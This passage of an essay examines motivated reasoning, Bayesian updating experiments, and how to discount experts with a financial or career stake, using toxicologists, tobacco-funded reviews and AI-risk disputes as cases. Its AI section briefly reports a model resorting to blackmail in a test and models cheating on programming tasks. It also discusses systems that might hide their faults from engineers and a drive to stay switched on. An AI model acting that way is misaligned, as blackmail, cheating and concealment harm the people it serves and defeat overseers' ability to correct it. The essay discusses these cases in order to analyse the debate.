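The result also means that responding to evidence just as Bayes's rule requires does not prove that someone has no directional goal, because the motivated person in the table responds that way too. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied British voters using a national survey that was under way when a video was unexpectedly released in the Partygate scandal, which concerned government gatherings during the pandemic. After the release, even supporters of the governing party came to think less of the government's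 performance. Onishi takes this as a sign that partisans are less likely to engage in motivated reasoning when the evidence of misconduct is clear and so is the responsibility for it. The change does show that supporters responded to evidence, but in Little's model, supporters who wanted to think well of the government would have moved in the same direction, from a higher starting point.

### What the proof assumes

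The proof works only if people want something to be true of the world, rather than wanting their estimate to be a particular number. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, defends this assumption by noting that a citizen may like to believe there will be peace, but is unlikely to take satisfaction in believing that the probability of war is exactly 0.87. Experts may be an exception, because an analyst who wants a reputation for moderation might like to stay near 50 per cent whatever happens. No prior beliefs would make an unmotivated person behave like that.

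The strength of the wish must also stay the same. If the colonel cares more about the missile the month the legislature votes on his budget, his estimate will rise that month without any new evidence. The penalty for departing from the evidence must take the form given above, because with a different form the wish might not act as a fixed multiplier. And the person must read each new report correctly. The wish may raise the odds, but it must not change a report's likelihood ratio or affect which reports the person notices and remembers.

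A wish that met all these conditions would do limited harm in the long run. After five reports with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, the evidence in the example would justify a probability of about 98 per cent, and the motivated person would believe 99.6 per cent. The harm is greatest when the evidence is inconclusive. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on people who choose between competing explanations of the same evidence, uses the same formula for a motivated belief. With a multiplier of 4, a probability of 1 per cent becomes about 4 per cent, but a probability of 33 per cent becomes 67 per cent. The colonel and the campaigner are unlikely to get five strong reports that all support the same conclusion, so a modest wish can keep their estimates far apart for years.

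Researchers have mostly tried to test the last condition, that people read new evidence correctly. If what people want to be true changes how they handle new evidence, they will depart from Bayes's rule in ways that a different prior cannot explain.

### Experiments that separate a wish from a prior

Researchers can look for such departures by giving people evidence whose strength everyone knows. Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans for the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans. After each answer, the participant saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. The signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who started at 50 per cent should have moved to 67 per cent after seeing TRUE. The researchers could calculate the correct second answer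 from any first answer. Moving too far after welcome signals, or not far enough after unwelcome ones, would be a sign of political bias. But the test would not detect bias in a participant whose wish had already raised her first answer if she then updated correctly.

The correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite an experiment in which people made basic addition errors when the errors led to more pleasant beliefs. In a card puzzle that Dawson, Gilovich and Regan published in 2002, people tested an unflattering stereotype of their own group. The right cards were also the same for everyone, but prior beliefs may still have affected which cards people chose. People have usually met many members of their own group who don't fit the stereotype, so they may have looked for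 the card that would disprove it because they thought it was false, and not only because they disliked it.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler reports an experiment that removes the effect of prior beliefs. Participants answered each factual question with a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message either that the truth was higher or that it was lower, and judged how likely the message was to have come from an honest source rather than one that always lied.

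Suppose the question is about a crime rate and the message is "higher". An honest source would send this message if the truth is higher than the participant's guess, and a lying source would send it if the truth is lower. The participant gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of "lower", and it is true for participants of every party, because each person's guess already reflects their prior beliefs. Participants nevertheless tended to trust the messages that moved them in the direction they preferred.

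Misreported guesses could still explain this without motivated reasoning. A participant who thinks the crime rate is very high but reports a more moderate number has an honest reason to believe a message that the true rate is higher. The design also works only with rather artificial messages, since few intelligence reports say merely that the truth is above or below the reader's best guess.

Thaler models a motivated reasoner as someone who gets an extra signal favouring the attractive conclusion each time news arrives. The wish then acts like a false likelihood ratio, which a researcher can detect, whereas in Little's model it acts like a prior. A companion paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), uses the same method to find out which questions prompt motivated reasoning. Good news alone did not prompt it. For threat assessment, this suggests that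 hoping for a peaceful or prosperous world may bias people less than wanting their party, or themselves, to look good.

All of these participants already had both wishes and a lifetime of other beliefs. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test has to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to love the Republican Party, but they can give people a position to argue for, or vary when people learn which answer their side prefers.

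### Learning your side before or after the evidence

Little and Nunnari built their experiments on the fact that, under Bayes's rule, the order in which people see evidence should not affect their final beliefs. People who dismiss arguments because they are unwelcome, however, can do so only once they know which ones are unwelcome. A Democrat who reads an argument against a policy before learning that her party supports it has already considered the argument. She might have dismissed it if she had known the party's position first. If the two orders led to different final beliefs, that would show that something had changed how people handled the evidence. Different priors could not explain the result, because the order is random.

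For their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Americans online, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each considered six recent ballot measures, proposed laws that a state's voters decide directly. Little and Nunnari chose measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a 2024 Colorado proposal to let voters rank candidates. They could therefore show one participant Democrats who supported a measure and Republicans who opposed it, and show another the reverse, without deceiving anyone. Participants gave the probability that they would vote for the measure, then saw these endorsements and a short argument for or against it, in random order, and gave the probability again.

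Many of the familiar signs of bias appeared. Participants rated arguments about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the arguments agreed with their existing views. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised the probability that they would vote for the measure by about 12 percentage points, while an argument for the measure rather than against it raised that probability by 5 to 6 points. But the endorsements had no more influence when people saw them first, which an older kind of study might not have checked before reporting motivated reasoning. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data ruled out an increase of even one percentage point. Knowing their party's position beforehand also didn't make people any better at remembering the arguments that suited it.

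This is good evidence that party loyalty did not distort how people read the arguments, though it doesn't show that loyalty had no effect. The 12 points may reflect a sensible belief that one's own party usually supports better laws, or a wish to agree with it, and we can't tell which from the order of the evidence. Little and Nunnari accept that their test, like almost any other, would miss a wish that only shifts a person's prior. They also had to choose measures that were not already clearly associated with a party, and people might read arguments about abortion or immigration differently.

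In the second study, 1,500 people considered three of the measures, this time without seeing anything about parties. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned each person to write an argument for or against each measure, and promised a bonus if it proved more persuasive than another participant's. Everyone read four short pieces of information before writing. Some learned which side they would argue before reading, and the others only afterwards.

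People who learned which side they had to argue after they had done the reading were still influenced by their side. Those who had to argue for a measure were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for it than those who had to argue against it. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points. Participants also estimated how many other people would support the measure, and could earn money for an accurate answer. Their estimates showed the same pattern at about half the size, which makes it less likely that they were merely playing their assigned role.

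The extra 5 points or so are the evidence for motivated reasoning. The first 7 could have many causes, including that people who search for good arguments find some. Even the extra points may not all come from biased reading. Participants who knew their side from the start tended to move toward it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote, and Little and Nunnari suggest that this may have added to the total. Participants also gave estimates after each piece of information. As they read the second, third and fourth pieces, those preparing to argue for a measure and those preparing to argue against it moved about 2 points further apart, which would account for roughly half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use helpful information in their arguments if they had known it was helpful when they read it, though they were not clearly better at remembering it. These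 last analyses of reading and argument are weaker evidence than the main result because Little and Nunnari chose them after seeing the data.

That main result agrees with earlier work. In experiments on bargaining before a trial, and at two international debating competitions, people came to favour the side they were randomly given. Where researchers also varied when people learned their side, the effect was typically larger if they learned it before seeing the evidence.

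Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians, activists and other people who argue for a living may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. This is an inference, since they recruited members of the public and did not compare them with professionals. It is plausible, and would cover both the colonel and the campaigner, who knew what they would be arguing long before the engineer wrote her report. But professionals may also have stronger accuracy goals, as Little and Nunnari acknowledge, and have usually read far more than four short pieces of information. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether 5 points is too high or too low for a specialist.

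### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

Other research seemed to give another reason to worry about experts. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which circulated from 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017, Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their politics. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The people who used the cream did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. But the cream can seem to work at first glance, because 223 is the biggest number. As one would expect, people who had scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to interpret the table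 correctly.

In the other version, the same numbers showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and his colleagues switched the labels for some participants, so that the right answer was sometimes that the ban worked and sometimes that it did not. People did better when the right answer suited their politics, especially the most numerate. Among them, people whose politics matched the right answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics it contradicted. Among the less numerate, the gap was about 25 points.

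Kahan's explanation was that people reason in ways that protect their standing in their group. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but holding the wrong opinion can cost her friends. It may therefore be rational for her to use her abilities to agree with them, and people with more ability do it better. (The reasoning applies less well to an official whose opinion does affect policy.)

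The experiment has the problem that Druckman and McGrath describe. People who support a gun ban mostly also believe that bans reduce crime. They have little reason to recheck a table that seems at first glance to agree with them, but good reason to suspect that they have misread one that seems to show the opposite, just as an accountant rechecks a total that looks wrong. Numerate people are the ones who can find the mistake when they check, so a larger gap among them could arise even if they don't want the table to support a particular answer.

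Tappin and colleagues make the same criticism of another of Kahan's experiments, in which participants took a short test of analytic thinking and then judged how valid it was. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that sceptics do. Each side rated the test as more valid when told that its own side scored higher, and the participants with the best scores disagreed most. But switching the information changed both how flattering the result was and how consistent it was with what participants already believed about the kind of people who accept climate change.

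When Tappin and colleagues used signals of known strength, they found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased, and analytic thinkers came closer to the correct Bayesian answer. *Reasoning about climate change* reports that the link between analytic ability and partisan bias disappeared once researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the climate. Analytic people gave more weight to those beliefs, which can be reasonable when they are unsure whether a source is reliable.

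Direct attempts to repeat the numeracy finding have also failed to support it. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues set out their methods in advance and did not find that bias grew with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy, Need for Cognition, and the Dark Factor of Personality*, numeracy again did not appear to increase bias toward people's own side, although the statistical support was only moderate. Support was much stronger for the finding that numerate people made smaller errors overall.

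Some other studies agree with Kahan. Tappin and colleagues list five, including Taber and Lodge's, in which more sophisticated people judged information in a more one-sided way. Those studies mostly measured how people rated arguments, and ratings are hard to interpret because they also depend on prior beliefs. On present evidence, an expert's ability is not a reason either to suspect her of bias or to rule it out.

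### What an outsider can diagnose

An outsider cannot infer a motive from the colonel's estimates alone, but can sometimes show that those estimates could not all come from applying Bayes's rule to any prior. Suppose the colonel puts the chance that the missile will soon be in service at 75 per cent. He says that a successful test next week would raise his estimate to 86, and that a failure would raise it to 80, because the rival would only risk a difficult test if the programme were well advanced. He can't be right about both, because his present estimate should be an average of the estimates he expects to hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. If a success would raise it, a failure must lower it. This proves that he has made a mistake, but it may come from confirmation bias or simple confusion, and the motivated person in Little's model would never make it.

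How someone reached a conclusion can reveal more than the conclusion itself. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that analyse data, describes two analysts who study the same reports of election irregularities and reach the same conclusion. One has updated a strong prior, and the other has searched for evidence that would help a favoured candidate. Only the intermediate steps can distinguish them. In the colonel's case, a reviewer would check early drafts of his assessment to see whether he tried several ways of counting the flights and kept the one that gave the highest figure.

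Watching for people who avoid evidence would miss most motivated reasoners, because most are unaware of their motive. In Bronnikov's model, a person who knows that she is a motivated reasoner may avoid information, especially precise information, which leaves her less room to believe what she likes. But a person who is unaware of her motive expects to learn something from the evidence and will look at it whenever that seems worthwhile.

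Dates can help too. If the colonel published the same estimate five years before he joined the missile defence programme, the job did not produce it, although the estimate may be why he took the job. If he changed his mind soon after he joined, the job may have changed it, or he may have seen secret files that would have persuaded anyone. An outsider could separate these explanations by comparing officers who had read the same files if the air force had chosen by lot which of them joined the programme, but air forces don't assign staff that way.

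## Weighing an expert's stake in a technology

Chemical companies and AI laboratories don't hire at random, so researchers studying how a stake affects experts have mostly had to compare people who already work for different employers or take money from different funders. They have done this for decades with chemicals, tobacco and medicines. The comparisons show large differences of opinion, but they rarely show whether the stake changed anyone's mind or whether employers and funders chose people who already agreed with them.

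### Chemicals, tobacco and medicines

Toxicologists often have to judge whether a chemical is dangerous to people from what it does to rats and mice. In a survey published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic put questions about such judgements to 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, a summary of that work, report that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. (Neil is Kraus under a later name.)

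Two later surveys repeated some of the questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports replies from 150 of the 490 members of the Canadian society. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports replies from 312 of the 857 members of the British society. The table gives the percentage in each group who agreed that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

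| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

Industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries, though the gap was much smaller in Britain. About 116 of the British respondents worked in industry and 82 in universities, and with groups of that size a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

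In Britain, 51.7 per cent of the industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 36.9 per cent of academics. The industry toxicologists became less confident only when told that the test had found cancer. This looks like the double standard that Taber and Lodge's students applied to unwelcome arguments, and it would suit a company that sells chemicals.

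But government toxicologists in Britain, who had nothing to sell, showed a similar drop, from 50.0 to 35.2 per cent. Toxicologists also have a scientific reason to trust a clean result more than an alarming one. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 85.5 per cent of the British respondents thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at such doses. People in industry also had more experience of testing products, while academics did more research and worked more with cells in glassware. Women, who tended to rate chemical risks higher, made up 38.1 per cent of the academics and 22.9 per cent of the industry staff. That difference can't explain much by itself, since even if women had been 20 points more likely than men to agree with the statement, it would account for only about three of the ten points. Slovic and colleagues conclude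 that affiliation has a real effect but that nobody has yet established its causes.

None of the three surveys followed toxicologists from before they took their jobs, so they can't show whether the jobs changed the toxicologists' views. A student who thinks the public worries too much about chemicals may be happier at a chemical company than one who avoids chemicals at home. The surveys also don't show which group was right. Academics have a stake too, since a danger that needs more study brings in grants.

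We know that passive smoking is harmful, so we can tell which experts were right about it. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews of the evidence published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those had authors who had taken tobacco industry money or joined industry-sponsored activities.

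Barnes and Bero found that the odds of concluding "not harmful" were 88.4 times higher for authors with tobacco ties, after adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Because the number of reviews was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 477, but even 16 is very large. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader could not have guarded against this difference by screening out poor-quality reviews.

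The gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure motivated reasoning. In a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero lists the industry's methods, which included paying for research that supported its position and suppressing or criticising research that did not. A company using these methods would look for scientists who already doubted the danger. Some authors may have come to doubt it after they took the money, and others may have written what they were paid to write.

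Medicine has the most evidence of this kind. A Cochrane review (Cochrane is a network that pools medical studies) found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers reported favourable results and conclusions more often than studies with other funding. Here too, researcher bias is only one possible cause. A company may fund trials only of products it expects to succeed, or test a new drug against a weak competitor. Either practice could produce favourable results even if everyone analysed the data honestly.

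Honest experts can still mislead an audience if someone else chooses which of them it hears. Suppose that 80 per cent of toxicologists would call a chemical safe if it were safe, and 20 per cent would if it were dangerous. An opinion of "safe" from a toxicologist picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the manufacturer interviews ten toxicologists and sends a regulator one who says "safe". The manufacturer is almost certain to find one if the chemical is safe, and has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, chance of finding one if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the opinion, even though the expert is sincere and would have said the same without being paid.

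### What people stand to gain from a view of AI

In the dispute over AI, developers, safety advocates and critics have the usual stakes in sales, donations and reputation, but they also have less obvious ones.

Employees of AI developers usually own shares or hope to, and the shares are worth more if the technology is powerful. This gives them a financial motive to believe that AI will soon transform the world, which is a premise of most arguments that it could be catastrophic. But few people want to believe that their work endangers their children, so most of them also have a motive to think AI is safe.

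Researchers at safety organisations would lose their salaries and their purpose if the danger went away. But many could earn more at an AI developer, so pay is a poor explanation of why they began to worry. Seth Herd, who studied biases in intelligence analysis for an American government research programme before turning to AI safety, suggests that people can become attached to seeing themselves as farsighted or willing to face doom. He adds that hope for a bright future can bias people the other way.

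Experts who doubt that machines will soon match human abilities may have spent their careers on methods that newer methods have displaced. Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and some of them compete with safety organisations for grants and legislators' time.

### The Mechanize exchange

A dispute from November 2025 shows how little readers can settle by looking at experts' stakes. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They begin their essay by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. The essay is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. A suspicious reader could explain both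 texts by money. The founders would lose their business if governments took the book's advice, and Yudkowsky and Soares have copies to sell and an institute to fund.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. They do not accuse the pair of writing for money. Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien preferences, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. If so, Barnett and colleagues say, weaker systems should already show signs of such preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in an online appendix, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, models that cheat on programming tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices, and so fit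 a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that friendly behaviour from today's chatbots is weak evidence, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They argue that such a plan is logically possible, but that nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

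This is a disagreement about a likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI system that would be safe when powerful has a 95 per cent chance of behaving well now. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would have a 90 per cent chance of behaving equally well, because its training rewarded good behaviour, should use a ratio of 95 to 90, or about 1.06. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would have misbehaved half the time should use 95 to 50, or 1.9. The first person learns almost nothing from a well-behaved chatbot, while the second learns a good deal. The cookie comparison supports the second figure only if AI systems are like coworkers, who were not trained to seem harmless and with whom we have long experience.

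The two sides also disagree about whether engineers can learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that engineers will get only one try, because a solution has to work on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they say AI systems will spend time in a similar position while engineers find and correct faults. They say this process has already made OpenAI's models much more obedient, from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as the company patched one problem after another. This is a good argument if dangerous faults show up in weaker systems. It is much less reassuring if a system hides its faults until it no longer needs to, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

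Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, which often produces the values the parents intended.

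Someone reposted the essay to a discussion forum, where some readers objected that arguments about future systems have to rely partly on logic, since the behaviour they describe may not appear until the systems are very capable. One reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Another wanted more empirical evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares, and offered to bet up to $10,000 that AI would not advance as fast as some people expect.

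A reader can weigh these arguments without knowing what anyone earns, but the experts' stakes are still a reason to look closely at the number the dispute depends on. A founder of Mechanize would find it comfortable to believe that a dangerous system would show signs of the danger, and someone who wrote a book about doom would find it comfortable to believe the opposite. Neither can cite a record of superhuman systems to show that the other is wrong.

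### Why else AI experts disagree

If stakes explained most of the disagreement, experts' opinions should depend on who employs them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is one of the few tests of this. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

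Safety researchers' average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. For the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. On both statements, the large gap is between safety researchers and the other two groups. Academics mostly lack a developer's financial stake, but they answered much as industry staff did. Industry staff might be expected to see safety work as a waste of time that slows progress, since their companies have an interest in moving quickly. But they agreed with that statement least of the three groups, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.14 for safety researchers.

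These averages come from very few people. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. By the same reasoning, only 14 people in industry did. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They may well have applied because they were already worried.

Field's own explanation is lack of knowledge. He asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew this term at least fairly well, and 63 per cent knew at most its name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which is too low.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated,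 but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15 per cent thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read a short passage, either a warning from a well-known researcher or forecaster or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. The warnings produced no statistically significant change in opinion. This result counts only a little against Field's explanation, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field and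 only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge, since they knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods.

Experts may also have different things in mind when they talk about AI. In Field's data, people who thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field relates this difference to how some researchers reason from the systems they have built, while others reason about the most advanced systems they can imagine. People can form either habit without a motive, though their jobs may encourage one or the other.

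Even the way an argument is laid out can greatly change an expert's estimate. Herd compares two well-known estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for disaster to occur and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent, which he later raised to about 10. Soares listed conditions that would all have to hold for things to go well, and put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Suppose someone who finds such questions hard gives each of six items a probability of 60 per cent, which multiplies out to about 5 per cent. Without wanting either answer, she will put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if the list describes the steps to disaster, and at 95 per cent if it describes the conditions for safety. People on opposite sides have also tried forecasting together to find out where their estimates differ.

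Experts also borrow opinions from each other. If one researcher partly bases her estimate on a colleague's, anyone who counts both estimates counts the colleague's opinion twice. According to Herd, this makes groups of like-minded experts more confident than their evidence allows. This would happen even if all of them were trying to be accurate, and because people mostly consult colleagues, their opinions would still come to match their employers'.

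### Do small biases add up?

Most biases that psychologists measure are modest. In 2026 Herd argued that they may still badly distort a complicated judgement, because a person may lean the same way when framing the question, choosing evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. The people she trusts may also lean that way at each of these four steps, which makes eight in all. Herd gave each step a factor by which it multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. The factors for what he calls a typical thinker are as follows.

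| Step | Her own bias | Bias from people she trusts | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Both are guesses; Herd found no usable studies |
| Choosing evidence | 1.9 | 2 | The first is from Hart and colleagues' pooled studies; the second is a guess |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | The first is from studies of political bias; the second is a guess informed by studies of trusted sources |
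| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | The first is from a few memory studies, some of which found no effect or the reverse; the second is a guess |

The eight factors multiply to 9.01. Herd assumes that the biases don't all favour the same conclusion, so applies a correction of 0.7, also a guess, which reduces the total to 6.60. A person who should be at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, would therefore be at 6.6 to 1, or about 87 per cent (86 in Herd's table).

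Herd makes the correction by taking 70 per cent of the amount by which 9.01 exceeds 1, and adding the 1 back. That treats biases for and against a claim differently. A bias of the same strength against the claim would divide the odds by 9.01, which is the same as multiplying them by 0.11. Applying Herd's correction to 0.11 gives 0.38, so the person would fall from 50 to 27 per cent, although the mirror image of 87 is 13. The way to avoid this is to apply the correction to the logarithm of the odds, where multiplying and dividing by the same number are equal and opposite steps:

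9.01^0.7 = 4.66

Odds of 4.66 to 1 are about 82 per cent. The difference is small beside the uncertainty in the factors. The three factors that rest most directly on experiments, 1.9, 1.12 and 1.1, multiply to only 2.34, which would take a person from 50 to 70 per cent without any correction. Most of the remaining increase is guesswork. Herd himself calls the figures little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own.

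Even the measured factors may not suit the calculation. The 1.9 describes how people choose articles, not how much the articles change their beliefs. Suppose a woman reads four articles on her own side and two on the other, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the side it supports. The two extra articles multiply her odds by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. With a ratio of 1.1 per article, they would multiply her odds by only 1.21. If she read 20 articles on her side and 10 on the other at 1.5 each, her odds would be multiplied by more than 50. She could also allow for having picked the articles herself. For the 1.12, Herd estimates that people rate welcome evidence about 12 per cent higher and assumes that the odds shift by the same proportion. But ratings also depend on prior beliefs, so some of the 12 per cent may not be bias.

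Biases multiply only if each one adds something new. If a man's friends send him articles that he would have chosen anyway, counting his choice and theirs separately counts one bias twice. Biases can also favour different conclusions. An engineer who believes that AI is safe may work among people who think it is dangerous. Her own four factors multiply to 2.93 and her colleagues' to 3.08. If the two sets work against each other, dividing the first by the second gives 0.95, and she ends at 49 per cent, which is almost exactly right even though she was biased at every step.

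Herd also models his typical thinker on ordinary participants in psychology experiments. For his average scientist, who takes care to look at evidence on all sides, the corrected total is 2.30, which gives about 70 per cent. Two such scientists with opposite biases and the same evidence would end at 70 and 30 per cent. Field cites two AI researchers who are much further apart, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and another who puts it below 1 per cent. Biases as large as Herd expects in scientists could not produce that gap alone, so the two researchers must also differ in their priors, their evidence or what they think AI is.

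His estimate covers confirmation bias from every cause, so we can't use it to decide how much to discount someone's view because they have a stake. It is still plausible that small biases can accumulate, which is a reason to distrust any long argument in which every doubtful step favours the same side.

### How much to discount

The toxicologists' answers allow a rough estimate of how much less weight an expert's opinion should get when the expert has a stake. Suppose university toxicologists doubt an alarming animal test in 70 per cent of cases where the chemical is harmless to people and 30 per cent of cases where it is harmful. Their doubt is then 2.3 times as likely if the chemical is harmless as if it is harmful, which would raise a listener's confidence that it is harmless from 50 to 70 per cent. In the American survey, 48.9 per cent of academics trusted such tests but only 22 per cent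 of industry toxicologists did, as if 55 per cent of those who would otherwise have trusted them had switched to doubt. If those people would doubt the test whether or not the chemical is harmful, an industry toxicologist's doubt has a ratio of only 1.3 and raises the listener's confidence to 56 per cent. With the smaller British gap, the ratio is 1.6 and the listener's confidence rises to 62 per cent.

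The American companies may have changed nobody's mind, but been 3.4 times as likely to hire a doubter as a believer. That would produce the same gap in the survey, and the ratio would be 1.5. Whether the job changed the expert's mind matters much less to a listener deciding how far to believe her than it does to her reputation. Either way, her opinion loses most, but not all, of its weight. These calculations depend on the invented figures of 70 and 30 per cent, and they assume that the whole gap comes from the stake or from hiring, so the discounts are probably too large.

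Reviews of passive smoking by authors with tobacco industry ties deserve almost no weight. Their odds of concluding that it was harmless were 88 times those of other authors. They hardly ever found harm, and since passive smoking is harmful, they must have been reaching the same conclusion whatever the truth was. Nobody has shown a comparable bias among AI developers or safety organisations, so a critic who dismisses their views to the same degree is assuming what still needs to be proved.

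The best starting point in weighing an expert's stake is what the expert would gain from the particular claim. If an engineer who owns shares in her company says its model is dangerous, the shares give no obvious reason to discount her claim. But if talk of danger also makes the model sound impressive, she deserves less extra credit for candour than she might seem to. If her stake would reward either answer, it is no reason to discount her claim.

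It helps to know whether an expert held her view before she had a stake in the technology. If she did, the stake is no reason to think less of her judgement. But her employer may have hired her for that view, so the listener should also ask who chose her to speak, and from how many candidates. Her testimony deserves almost no weight if a company picked her from ten candidates for her opinion, even if she is entirely sincere, and nearly full weight if a court or a scientific academy picked her without knowing her opinion.

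An expert's role at her employer also matters. Listeners should discount the claims of someone whose job is to argue a case more than those of someone whose job is to find faults, because having to argue a side can change what people believe. An engineer who will have to answer for an accident next year has a strong reason to be accurate, but a forecaster whose claim nobody can check for 20 years does not. If the forecaster also has a stake in the technology, listeners should rely on her arguments and give her confidence little weight.

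An industry expert's views are best compared with those of people who know as much as she does but have a different stake. If university and government scientists agree with her, her stake hardly matters. If they disagree, the size of the gap gives a rough upper limit on how much to discount her view, and the listener should then apply the same test to the scientists. In Field's survey, the safety researchers' answers stood out from those of the academics, while the industry staff's did not. This would justify a small discount at most for the safety researchers, because there were only seven of them and their knowledge of the subject could explain the difference.

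## Judging a rival's intentions

The colonel and the campaigner could agree on every detail of the missile and still disagree about what the rival wants it for. Outsiders can count launchers, test flights and factories, but intentions exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who may hide them, disagree about them or change them. The rival's actions rarely settle the question, because a frightened state and a greedy one do many of the same things.

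### Why a frightened state looks like a greedy one

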